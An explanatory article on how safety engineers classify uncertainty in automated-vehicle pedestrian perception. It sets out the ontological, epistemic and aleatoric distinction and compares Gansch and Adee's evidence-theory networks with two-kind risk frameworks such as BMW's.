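# Ontological, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in road-vehicle perception

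## Perception, pedestrians and the three kinds of uncertainty

A vehicle that drives itself, or brakes on its own in an emergency, first has to establish what is on the road around it. Its perception system collects raw signals from sensors and uses software to turn them into a list of objects with their classes, positions and motions. Much of this software relies on machine learning, so engineers train it on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

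The list can be wrong, and researchers classify uncertainty about it by its source. Machine-learning researchers usually work with two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge about something the model represents, and more data or analysis can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains for a given model and given inputs, however much data anyone collects. Some safety engineers add ontological uncertainty, which is ignorance of something relevant that the model does not represent at all. The disagreement over this third kind matters in practice because a manufacturer has to argue that a vehicle is acceptably safe before releasing it, and must somehow account for things nobody thought of.

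### How signals become a list of objects

A camera records light, so it captures colour and texture but gives distance only indirectly. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echoes. Lidar works similarly with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a set of points in space where the light hit a surface. Automated vehicles typically carry all three, as Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), and the perception software fuses their signals into a "world model" whose core is the object list.

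A neural network puts a box around each object it finds in a camera image and assigns the object a category (pedestrian, car, truck) and a confidence, a number for how likely the category is to be right. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes this as the standard output. Lidar detectors produce three-dimensional boxes in much the same way. The motion planner, the software that sets the vehicle's path and speed, then acts on the boxes.

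Engineers can have the system discard boxes that look doubtful, but a stricter threshold removes more true boxes as well as more false ones. Patel and Jung (2026) study this trade-off for lidar detection of cars in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. When the system rejects a true box, the planner receives no detection of that car. The same trade-off applies to pedestrians.

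In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) add an easily overlooked step, which is deciding what counts as a pedestrian before training a detector. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, with attributes such as pose, extent and activity. The world produces sensor data, and the software infers an instance of the concept from that data. A woman may be standing still while the software's hypotheses about her include other states. The software may output a probability for each state or only a single best estimate.

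Hoss and colleagues divide the possible errors into three types. The list may give the wrong state, such as too low a speed for a road user. It may be wrong about existence, omitting a real person or including a ghost object. Or it may give the wrong class, such as labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist. An omission is the most obvious danger, because nothing in the list would make the planner slow down for the missing person. A wrong class can also cause planning errors, since cyclists and pedestrians move differently and the planner has to predict where each will be a second later.

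### A hazard with no broken part

The standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. But a perception system can miss a pedestrian without any malfunction, even when the lens is clean, the processor runs correctly and the software executes exactly as its developers wrote it.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses such cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Some of these insufficiencies are gaps in the specification. For example, the system cannot process an uncommon road sign properly if nobody specified what to do about it. Others are performance limits, such as the range of a sensor.

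An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance on the road that sets off a system reaction contributing to a hazard. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception software, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the confusion. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car that cannot correctly predict the behaviour of a pedestrian behind an obstruction. The specification never mentioned hidden areas, and the triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in one. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, this gap leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

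The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, warned in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that reflective clothes that make people stand out to human drivers may hide them from automatic braking. According to the magazine Safety+Health, researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy, with no road lighting and at two lighting levels, and two of the three vehicles struck the dummy on most runs. Earlier IIHS research found, however, that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall.

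They are also improving. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested cars travelling at 25 mph with a robotic adult crossing in front of them. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that the share of impacts avoided at night rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

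### Where the system may drive, and what its makers know

One defence is to limit the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its makers specify that it can operate. These include roads, weather, time of day, speeds, and the system's own sensing capabilities. Fraunhofer suggests, for example, that engineers could vouch for a pedestrian detector only for people 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away, and with less than half the body hidden. Such limits make it easier for the training data to cover the domain. Fraunhofer considers such coverage impossible for road traffic as a whole.

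The limits help only partly, because conditions vary within any useful domain. Patel and Jung selected thresholds for rejecting doubtful detections in one condition and applied them unchanged in another. When they counted each lidar frame as separate evidence, some thresholds chosen at near distance or in clear weather let through too many wrong detections at far distance or in rain. But successive frames of one drive resemble each other, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to settle whether the thresholds had failed. The result is therefore more a warning than a finding, but either way, separate evidence is needed for each condition.

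ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of scenes on the road. Khan, in a conference paper on the website of the American road-safety regulator, explains that it sorts them by safety and by the developers' knowledge of the situation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. The examples in the table are illustrations, apart from the skateboarder.

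| Area | Do the developers know the scenario? | Is it hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, in full view |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| 3 | No | Yes | A detector ignores a person on a skateboard |
| 4 | No | No | The car safely passes an odd object that nobody anticipated |

*PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, attributes the skateboarder example to the standard itself. The detector ignores the skateboarder because people on foot in the training data never moved so fast. Once the standard describes this scenario, it is no longer unknown to anyone who reads it. Developers shrink Area 2 by testing specific scenarios and changing the system. They shrink Area 3 by discovering scenarios on test drives, in simulation or by watching vehicles in use, without expecting to find them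 all. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, written for the automotive testing industry, defines the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones.

European law has a similar structure. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), by the French transport directorate DGITM, summarises the EU regulation on approving automated driving systems. The regulation prescribes tests that include a crossing pedestrian and lists rain, fog and light intensity among the conditions to handle. It also requires manufacturers to generate scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations inside the ODD, but this requirement does not cover situations that nobody could reasonably foresee.

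### One kerb at dusk

All three kinds of uncertainty can arise when a car drives along a town street at dusk and one person is standing at the kerb ahead.

Even if the sensors captured the person perfectly, down to the angle of the head, the software could not be certain whether they would step out in the next second. Two people in the same posture at the same kerb may do different things, so the software can at best give a probability. More recordings of people at kerbs would make that probability more accurate, but the aleatoric uncertainty would remain because they would not turn it into a yes or a no. The failing light adds more aleatoric uncertainty, and *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives night-time camera images and distant objects with few lidar reflections as typical sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is defined for given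 inputs because a better sensor would remove part of it.

Suppose instead that the person uses a wheelchair. The developers knew about wheelchair users and included them, but have few recordings of them at night. If the detector misses the person in 2 of 40 independent recordings, the observed miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17% (a 95% confidence interval). With 200 misses in 4,000 recordings, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to roughly 4.3% to 5.7% because epistemic uncertainty has fallen. Collecting more recordings doesn't change the detector's miss rate, but retraining the detector on them may well lower it.

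(Wheelchair users also show why the definition of a pedestrian matters. Are they "riders"? Czarnecki and Salay call this sort of ambiguity conceptual uncertainty, and it can lead people who label the training images to label the same person differently.)

Finally, suppose the person wears a full animal costume with a large false head. No image in the training data looks like this, and it never occurred to the developers that one might. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, define this ontological uncertainty as complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system. The detector may miss the person or classify them as a dog. It may also happen to classify them correctly, since ontological uncertainty does not guarantee an error. Another million recordings of people in coats would do little to help. Someone has to think of costumes, or encounter one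 on the road, and then extend the model. Costumed pedestrians are then a known but rare case, and the remaining uncertainty about them is epistemic.

This last classification is disputed. In the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022), Maram Akila and Joachim Sicking use almost the same example, a pedestrian in a lion costume around carnival season, but classify it as epistemic uncertainty. In their account, the training data doesn't cover this part of the range of possible inputs, so an estimator of epistemic uncertainty should at least flag the person as a new "object". According to the 2020 review of object detection, epistemic uncertainty should likewise be high for an object absent from the training data. Both sources describe what an estimator should do, and the lion example is a thought experiment that nobody tested on the road.

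Much of the disagreement is about what "the model" means. If it means the trained network, an unfamiliar input falls where there is no training data, which looks like any other shortage of data. If it means everything the developers believe about the road, the lion costume reveals a possibility they never considered, so none of the figures they had calculated allowed for it. Even then the case is unclear, because Czarnecki and Salay's definition of a pedestrian already covers a person in a lion costume.

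Engineers hold three views on how to classify uncertainty. Gansch and Adee keep ontological uncertainty separate because they think it needs different remedies. Others use only epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers even that distinction helpful but "not crucial", since probability theory can include both in a risk estimate. A third group grades ignorance by degree instead of sorting it into kinds. The methods are less clearly divided than the views. Gansch and Adee themselves use evidence theory, with a combined car/pedestrian state for epistemic uncertainty and a separate "unknown" state for ontological uncertainty.

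## The case for a separate ontological kind

Gansch and Adee, two researchers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, first presented their case in 2020 at DATE, a European conference on electronic design. They use "the model" broadly to mean everything the developers believe about the vehicle and the road, and they locate uncertainty in that model. Apart from a few inherently random physical processes, people are uncertain about the road because their models of it are rough, incomplete or wrong.

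The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The organisation that develops the vehicle is the controller, and the vehicle in traffic is the system it controls. The organisation learns about traffic through domain analysis, the study of the conditions the vehicle will meet. It acts on traffic by building the vehicle and putting it on the road, and it uses prototypes and field observation to assess the results. Gansch and Adee cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An organisation that misunderstands the road can build the wrong vehicle even if it follows its own procedures perfectly.

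Some of these models exist only in people's heads, including knowledge that an experienced engineer could not write down. Others are explicit, such as equations, diagrams and failure analyses. The trained network is one product of these models. It may have been trained without images of people in costumes because the developers never thought of them or because they could not get the pictures. Gansch and Adee treat only the first case as an ontological problem.

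### Two planets and a third

To explain the three kinds of uncertainty, Gansch and Adee imagine a universe that contains only two planets. Each planet has evenly distributed mass, so a modeller can treat it as a point. One model uses Newton's laws to calculate, with no uncertainty, where both planets will be at any later time from their starting positions and velocities.

A modeller could also ignore Newton's laws, record the planets' positions many times, and map how often each planet occupies each region of space. This is a legitimate model too. Newton's equations suit a satellite's trajectory, while frequencies suit the chance of a meteor impact. But a modeller who has only the map can give only a probability for where a planet is now. This uncertainty, which the paper calls aleatory rather than aleatoric, is irreducible for this choice of model, but switching to Newton's equations would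 remove it.

Epistemic uncertainty enters the example through both the map and the equations. The map is exact only after infinitely many observations, so after a finite number the recorded frequencies differ from the true ones, and each new sighting tends to narrow the gap. The equations treat planets as points, but real planets are lumpy and have uneven surfaces, so the results are slightly wrong even though Newton's laws still hold. Adding up the gravitational pull of every part of each planet would be more accurate, but it would require the full distribution of mass, which may be unknown. In both cases the modeller knows that something is missing, which is why Gansch and Adee call epistemic uncertainty a "known unknown".

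Then the planets start to move in a way that neither model predicts, because there is a third planet. Nobody had included it, and all past experience had supported the belief that there were two. The possibility of such an omission is ontological uncertainty, the "unknown unknown". Observation matters here too, because it exposed the problem. But fixing the problem requires adding the third planet to the model, since recalculating the orbits of two planets more precisely will not help.

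### Accuracy, correctness and surprise

As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee associate epistemic uncertainty with a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty with its correctness. They also suggest a subjective test based on how surprised people are by the new behaviour, but admit that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred.

In their own example, a model that treats a lumpy planet as a point is, strictly speaking, incorrect as well as inaccurate, because it leaves out the mountains. The mountains differ from the third planet mainly in that the modeller knowingly left them out. The distinction therefore depends on whether the modeller is aware of the omission, so the same omission can be epistemic for one team and ontological for another.

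Road traffic offers plenty of examples of ontological uncertainty. Adee (2023) recalls in a doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, that Volvo's self-driving cars had a system for detecting large animals but could not detect kangaroos in Australia because they move irregularly. An Australian engineer might well have included kangaroos from the start. Adee also mentions e-scooters, which were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. A model of the road that was complete when the developers wrote it can become incomplete as traffic changes, so Adee thinks that ontological uncertainty can never be eliminated during a vehicle's lifetime.

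Gansch and Adee propose measuring surprise as the conditional entropy between the system and its model, which is roughly how much uncertainty about the system remains for someone who has the model. But they also use conditional entropy to characterise epistemic uncertainty, so a high value would not show whether the uncertainty was ontological or epistemic. Calculating it would also require a probability for everything the real system might do, including the things missing from the model.

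They still want a third kind because it needs a different remedy. Finding an omission takes a more thorough domain analysis, not just more data. They sort the available measures into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. They also want the assurance argument, which is the structured case that the vehicle is acceptably safe, to show that the developers have dealt with ontological uncertainty properly, since nobody can rule out surprises on a public road.

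### A network with room for the unknown

Safety engineers often look for weaknesses with a fault tree. They start from an unwanted event, such as a car failing to brake, and trace it back through AND and OR gates to its basic causes. In the standard version, an event always follows when its causes are present. Perception rarely works like that, since heavy rain may or may not make a detector miss a person. Fault trees also treat the basic causes as independent, and Adee points out that this is hard to defend for weather and road surface conditions.

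Gansch and Adee instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities and each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. Their example has two quantities, the actual object in front of the camera and the perception system's classification of it. The developers designed the system for cars and pedestrians but suspect that it will encounter other things, so they add a third possible object, "unknown".

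| Actual object | Share of all objects | Output: car | Output: pedestrian | Output: car/pedestrian | Output: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

All the numbers are illustrative. The "car/pedestrian" column records what the analysts do not know about the classifier, which never produces that output itself. For 5% of cars, they expect the system to report either a car or a pedestrian but cannot say which.

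Ordinary probability would make them divide this 5% between the two outputs, perhaps equally, which would suggest knowledge they don't have. Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, lets them leave it undivided, because they can assign belief mass to a set of possibilities without specifying how it splits among the members. Each outcome then has a belief, which is the mass committed to that outcome alone, and a plausibility, which is all the mass that does not contradict it.

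Multiplying each row by the share of objects it applies to gives the mass for every combination:

| Actual object | Output: car | Output: pedestrian | Output: car/pedestrian | Output: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5400 | 0.0030 | 0.0300 | 0.0270 |
| Pedestrian | 0.0015 | 0.2700 | 0.0150 | 0.0135 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0700 |
| Total | 0.5415 | 0.2730 | 0.0650 | 0.1105 |

The belief in the output "pedestrian" is therefore 0.273. The undivided 0.065 could all belong to "pedestrian" too, so the plausibility is 0.273 + 0.065 = 0.338. The analysts therefore expect the system to report a pedestrian for between 27.3% and 33.8% of the objects it encounters.

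The system reports nothing for about 11% of objects (the "none" column, which totals 0.1105). Unknown objects contribute 0.07 of that total, so they account for about 63% of misses (0.07 / 0.1105), even though they make up only a tenth of all objects. Cars account for about 24% of misses and pedestrians for about 12%.

If the developers had left out the unknown state and kept cars and pedestrians in the same two-to-one ratio, the same arithmetic would attribute 67% of the missed objects to cars and 33% to pedestrians. The sensible response would then be to collect more pictures of cars and pedestrians. With the unknown state included, it makes more sense to find out what the missed objects are.

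(The network has no state for an empty road, so the 63% applies only when there is an object to miss. A real system reports nothing mostly because nothing is there. To use the result, engineers need some other way of spotting the misses, such as a person reviewing the recordings.)

The table also has an error in the row for unknown objects, where the probabilities add up to 0.9 instead of 1, leaving the grand total at 0.99. The row is identical in the conference proceedings and in the online copy of Gansch and Adee's paper. The error hardly affects the conclusion. If the missing 0.1 belongs under "none", unknown objects make up 66% of the misses instead of 63%. If it belongs under "car/pedestrian", the share stays at 63% and the plausibility of "pedestrian" rises from 0.338 to 0.348. Scaling the row up to 1 gives a share of 66% and a plausibility of 0.340. The belief in "pedestrian" remains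 0.273 in all of these cases, and would rise only to 0.283 if the whole missing amount belonged under "pedestrian" itself.

The example only partly separates epistemic from ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee consider the separation clear, with epistemic uncertainty in the undecided output and ontological uncertainty in the unknown object. But 0.02 of the 0.065 gap between belief and plausibility, nearly a third, comes from unknown objects. An engineer who saw only the gap and attributed it to a shortage of data about cars and pedestrians would be partly wrong.

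### Evidential networks and their extension

Adee's thesis takes up this problem. An evidential network is a Bayesian network that uses belief masses in place of probabilities. The analyst lists all the possible states of a quantity and can then assign mass to any state or combination of states. The masses add up to 1, and the empty combination, "none of the above", receives zero. This assumes a closed world, in which one of the listed states must be the true one. The single gap between belief and plausibility also does not indicate whether the missing knowledge is epistemic or ontological.

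The extended evidential network adds a state *u* for everything the analysts have not considered. Adee sorts the sets of states into three groups. Sets that combine several known states represent epistemic uncertainty, the set containing only *u* represents ontological uncertainty, and sets that combine *u* with known states represent a mixture of the two. Each group has its own plausibility for an outcome, which is the belief in that outcome plus the mass of the group's sets that include it.

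The thesis illustrates this with a lidar system that detects cars. Experts judge that hidden objects and reflections affect the lidar's performance, which in turn affects detection. Their estimates lead to the following masses:

- 0.40 for "detected"
- 0.116 for "not detected"
- 0.116 for "unknown"
- 0.168 for "detected or not detected"
- 0.20 for all three states together

The belief in "detected" is 0.40. Its epistemic plausibility is 0.40 + 0.168 = 0.568, and its mixed plausibility is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Its ontological plausibility is 0.40, the same as the belief.

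Adee intends each gap to indicate a remedy: refining the model's parameters if the epistemic gap is large, replacing the model if the ontological gap is large, and doing both if the mixed gap is large. The epistemic gap does behave as intended. It is 0.20 when the lidar performs poorly and 0.10 when the lidar performs well, so the experts should look for better evidence about detection at low performance.

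The ontological gap is zero for every known outcome, whatever the experts believe, because the set containing only *u* has nothing in common with an outcome such as "detected" and so cannot add to its plausibility. The thesis's figures show this (0.40 and 0.40 overall, 0.30 and 0.30 at low performance, 0.50 and 0.50 at high). All the information is in the 0.116 that the experts gave directly to "unknown", and Adee acknowledges that this state alone represents the ontological uncertainty. It is also rather vague what this value means when the question is whether a lidar detects a car. Adee suggests that it may express the experts' belief about how the system's development has addressed SOTIF.

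The extension would not fix the earlier example either. It sorts masses by the states in the output, and "car/pedestrian" combines two known states, so the 0.02 from unknown objects would still count as epistemic.

### Evidence theory without the third kind

Engineers can use the same mathematics and leave ontological uncertainty out. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, cite extended evidential networks as earlier work but include no unknown state in their own analysis. They study a car travelling at 60 km/h on a country road in rain and patchy fog, preparing to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the opposite lane. They list eleven sources of uncertainty for the car's lidar and classify eight as aleatoric (including rain and fog), two as epistemic, and the sensor's performance as both.

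Patel and Jung list four outcomes: the system detects a cyclist, detects a truck, misses an object, or reports one that isn't there. They derive belief masses for these outcomes from simulation and then have to combine masses from different sources, which often conflict.

Suppose one source assigns a mass of 0.8 to "cyclist detected" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while another assigns 0.6 to "object missed" and leaves 0.4 undecided. The two claims cannot both be true, so the product of their masses, 0.48, measures the conflict. Dempster's original rule discards the conflicting mass and scales up the rest, so the belief in "cyclist detected" becomes 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62. Patel and Jung use Ronald Yager's modification, which adds the conflicting mass to the undecided part. Belief then stays at 0.32 and plausibility is 0.88, a wide gap that better represents the contradiction between the sources.

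Patel and Jung use this gap to rank the sources. Rain intensity, the sensor's performance and the type of surface have a high impact by this measure. Scattering of the laser signal and rain intensity rank highest in a second analysis, which measures how much belief and plausibility vary with conditions. Scattering was in the lowest class in the first ranking, so an engineer's priorities would depend on which measure they trusted. Patel and Jung also warn that assigning the masses is partly subjective and that the results are sensitive to the choice of combination rule.

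The analysis can omit an unknown state partly because it lists what the detector does, whereas Gansch and Adee list what is on the road. If the lidar misses a fallen sofa, that counts as a missed object, just as a missed cyclist would. This may be enough to estimate how often the system misses objects, but it does not separate misses that more training in fog might prevent from misses of objects nobody had considered. Patel and Jung propose only familiar measures: algorithms that adapt to the weather, noise reduction, and more simulated training data from extreme weather.

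### A known unknown

There is an obvious objection to the unknown state. Gansch and Adee describe ontological uncertainty as not knowing that one does not know, and then they write "unknown" into the network and give it a probability of 0.1. Developers who expect one object in ten to fall outside their categories are well aware of the gap. By the paper's own definitions that is a known unknown, and so epistemic. (The paper also treats the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 together as the aleatory uncertainty of the world model, so the 0.1 has two jobs already.)

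Adee comes close to conceding this. According to the thesis, no algorithm can quantify ontological uncertainty, because anything an algorithm quantifies is epistemic by definition. Any figure for it is purely an expert's guess, which data cannot easily replace because datasets generally have no label for unknown states. When the thesis turns to recordings from a real lidar, it uses an ordinary causal Bayesian network and statistical tests.

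The guess also affects the result far more than the misprint in the table does. If unknown objects make up a share *p* of everything the system encounters, their share of the misses is 0.7*p* / (0.7*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*)). This is 63% with *p* = 0.1, but only 14% with *p* = 0.01. Unknown objects account for most of the misses only if *p* is above about 6%.

The 0.7 is even harder to defend. It is meant to be the chance that the system misses an object of a kind nobody has thought of, but that chance surely depends on the object. A person in a lion costume, a kangaroo and a fallen sofa would not look alike to a detector. The developers could average over such objects only if they knew which ones occur and how often, and then the objects would no longer be unknown.

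A defender can answer that the state is only a placeholder in the analysis for whatever is missing from the list, and doesn't describe the sofa or the kangaroo. If many of the misses could belong to that state, the engineers have a reason to go back to domain analysis. This is close to Gansch and Adee's own view, since they value the distinction for helping engineers choose a suitable measure.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) gives this reply some support but also limits it. Fauriat mainly argues that factors outside a model do not widen its error bars, because the error bars cover only what the model includes. The essay is a philosophical argument with no new data. Fauriat works at CEA, the French atomic energy commission, and discloses that a language model generated the essay's prose.

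The car and pedestrian network supports this. With the unknown state, the interval for the output "pedestrian" runs from 0.273 to 0.338, a width of 0.065. Without it, the interval runs from about 0.303 to 0.353, a width of 0.05. The result looks more precise when the developers leave something out of the analysis, which is a good argument for including some reminder that the list may be incomplete.

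But Fauriat also argues that any attempt to formalise ontological uncertainty creates another model with its own blind spots. Once "unknown" has a probability and a row of outputs, the developers can be wrong about that row in ways they haven't imagined. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a 2023 paper that cites Gansch and Adee, likewise places ontological uncertainty at a level where reliable numbers are no longer possible. Fauriat recommends habits such as adversarial reviews and imagining in advance that the project has failed, rather than formulas. Fauriat also suggests that engineers add an "and what if we are missing something" branch to the outcomes they consider, which is more or less the unknown state without its probability.

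The reply therefore justifies the extra state but not the numbers attached to it. Gansch and Adee illustrate the state's benefit but do not test it, because they do not compare developers who use the state with developers who don't. A team could also skip the network, review a sample of missed objects and count how many fall outside the team's categories. That would give a better figure than 0.1, but only for objects common enough to appear in the sample, which the reviewers would by then have seen.

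## The case for two kinds only

Engineers who work with only two kinds of uncertainty accept that developers overlook things, but they count the result as epistemic uncertainty, which already covers missing knowledge. In their view, a developer who forgot about kangaroos lacked knowledge that was available, and a third kind would only subdivide epistemic uncertainty by how surprised someone was.

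### A division that depends on the model

The classic statement of this position comes from structural engineering. In *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?* (2009), Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen treat the division as relative to the model an engineer has chosen. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, calls the paper seminal and credits it with stressing that analysts must be clear about their assumptions. Li gives the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their model of the randomness is also uncertain, and longer records would reduce that uncertainty.

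Earthquake engineers have the same problem. *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) ties the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty to how simplified a model is. A model that predicts shaking only from an earthquake's size and distance has to treat the effect of local soil as random scatter. If the engineer adds soil to the model, a survey could measure part of that scatter.

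Gansch and Adee accept this, since the uncertainty in their map of planets is irreducible only for someone who uses the map. Although engineers can move the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by changing the model, *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for a reason to draw it: the distinction lets an analyst explore which uncertainties more information could reduce. By this test, the developers' uncertainty about kangaroos was clearly epistemic, because they could have reduced it by asking an Australian.

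Some go further and want only one kind. In a review of guidance on earthquake hazards, the American National Academies question whether analysts need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because the epistemic share depends on which models the analysts select. The review also reports the statistician Bruno de Finetti's view that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge.

### How machine learning adopted the pair

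*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) names Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal among the researchers who popularised the distinction in machine learning, with a 2017 paper on computer vision. In their version, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right values for the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Training finds one set of weights that fits the labelled images, but many other sets would fit them about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over these sets and averages their predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains once the weights are fixed.

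*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* mentions a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but extremely rare in Western Europe. Suppose developers train a detector only on European streets. Different sets of weights may give the same labels to every car and cyclist in the training data but different labels to the tricycle, such as "car" and "cyclist", because no training image constrains how they classify it. Labelled pictures of tricycles would resolve the difference, which is why machine-learning researchers expect an unseen object to show up as epistemic uncertainty.

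Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data the developers add. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible by training on data from new regions of the input space. A million more pictures of people in coats would come from a region already covered by the training data, so uncertainty about a lion costume can still be epistemic even though those pictures would not reduce it.

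Someone still has to find the new region, which Czarnecki and Salay think takes extensive validation testing and field data. The detector's output is also limited, because a standard classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes. If "tricycle" is not on that list, every set of weights gives it a probability of zero, and so does their average. Disagreement among the sets about a tricycle can serve as a warning, but however large it is, it cannot identify the object.

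(The pair has critics within machine learning too. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds it contradictory and not expressive enough, but its remedy is a different framework for predictions and decisions, not an ontological kind.)

### One risk estimate for both

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* applies the two-kind view to a car that customers can buy. It describes how BMW developed its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The paper's example of epistemic uncertainty is the diameter of the wheels, which the car needs to calculate its speed from their rotation. The diameters are quite uncertain just after the car starts, and measurements during the drive reduce that uncertainty. A pedestrian's sudden appearance in the lane is aleatoric, because collecting data does not make it less likely.

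Uncertainty about the pedestrian and uncertainty about the wheel diameter both affect whether the car stops in time. If the assumed diameter is 1% too small, the car is going 1% faster than it calculates, and its braking distance is about 2% longer. The engineer needs the probability of a collision, which depends on both uncertainties.

The framework's example is a car with three sensors that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Engineers test each sensor on 1,000 encounters and estimate its miss rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). This formula comes from treating every miss rate as equally likely before the test, then averaging all the rates, weighted by how well each fits the result.

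| Sensor | Misses in 1,000 encounters | Observed rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/1002 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/1000 | 2/1002 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/1000 | 3/1002 |

If the sensors fail independently, the estimates give a probability of about 11 in a million that at least two miss the same pedestrian. The observed rates alone would give only 2 in a million, because sensor 1 would appear to be perfect. Allowing for the limited data therefore raises the estimate more than fivefold. The final figure includes both the randomness of each miss and the engineers' incomplete knowledge of how often misses occur. (Independence is a strong assumption. The framework itself warns that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object.)

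This is normal practice in other fields. JCSS's *Basis of uncertainty modelling*, a reference text on structural safety, tells engineers to bring uncertainties from all essential sources into one model. PNNL, an American national laboratory, reports that people sometimes say of nuclear-safety analysis that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it does not affect the insights relevant to a decision. The three-sensor estimate passes this test, since relabelling its ingredients would leave it at 11 in a million.

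But two detectors with the same estimated miss rate can carry different risks. Suppose one has missed none of 98 pedestrians and another has missed 99 of 9,998. The formula gives both a miss rate of 1%, so the expected number of misses is the same. However, the probability of missing the next two pedestrians in a row is about 1 in 5,050 for the first detector and 1 in 9,900 for the second, because a miss by the barely tested detector suggests that its true rate is higher than 1%. A manufacturer that installs the first detector in 100,000 cars takes a bigger risk, since an error in the estimate would affect every car.

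*Alternative metrics for design decisions based on separating aleatory and epistemic probabilistic uncertainties* (Hickey and Langley, 2022) proposes measures that keep the two apart for this sort of design choice. BMW's engineers also use the distinction when the estimated risk is too high. They analyse which inputs contribute most, to see where the system needs improvement (which reduces aleatoric uncertainty) and where they need more data (which reduces epistemic uncertainty). The distinction is therefore "not crucial" for calculating the risk, but it still helps in deciding what to do about it, much as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen proposed.

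### The outcome nobody listed

Those who want a third kind have a good reply. An analyst can assign probability only to the outcomes on a list, and those probabilities add up to 1, so anything missing from the list gets zero. More data on the listed outcomes cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the missing outcome then occurs, the rule cannot be applied, because the outcome had a probability of zero under every possibility in the model and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

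FutureLearn, an online-course provider, uses a die to illustrate a model with a missing outcome. Someone who doesn't know that a die has six faces builds a model die with only the numbers 1 to 5. Its rolls average 3, however many times the person rolls it, while a real die averages 3.5. FutureLearn calls this epistemic uncertainty, so at least some teachers of the two-kind view include missing outcomes in it. Someone who rolled a real die 20 times would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one six, but strange objects on the road can be far rarer than sixes, so their absence from a model could take much longer to discover.

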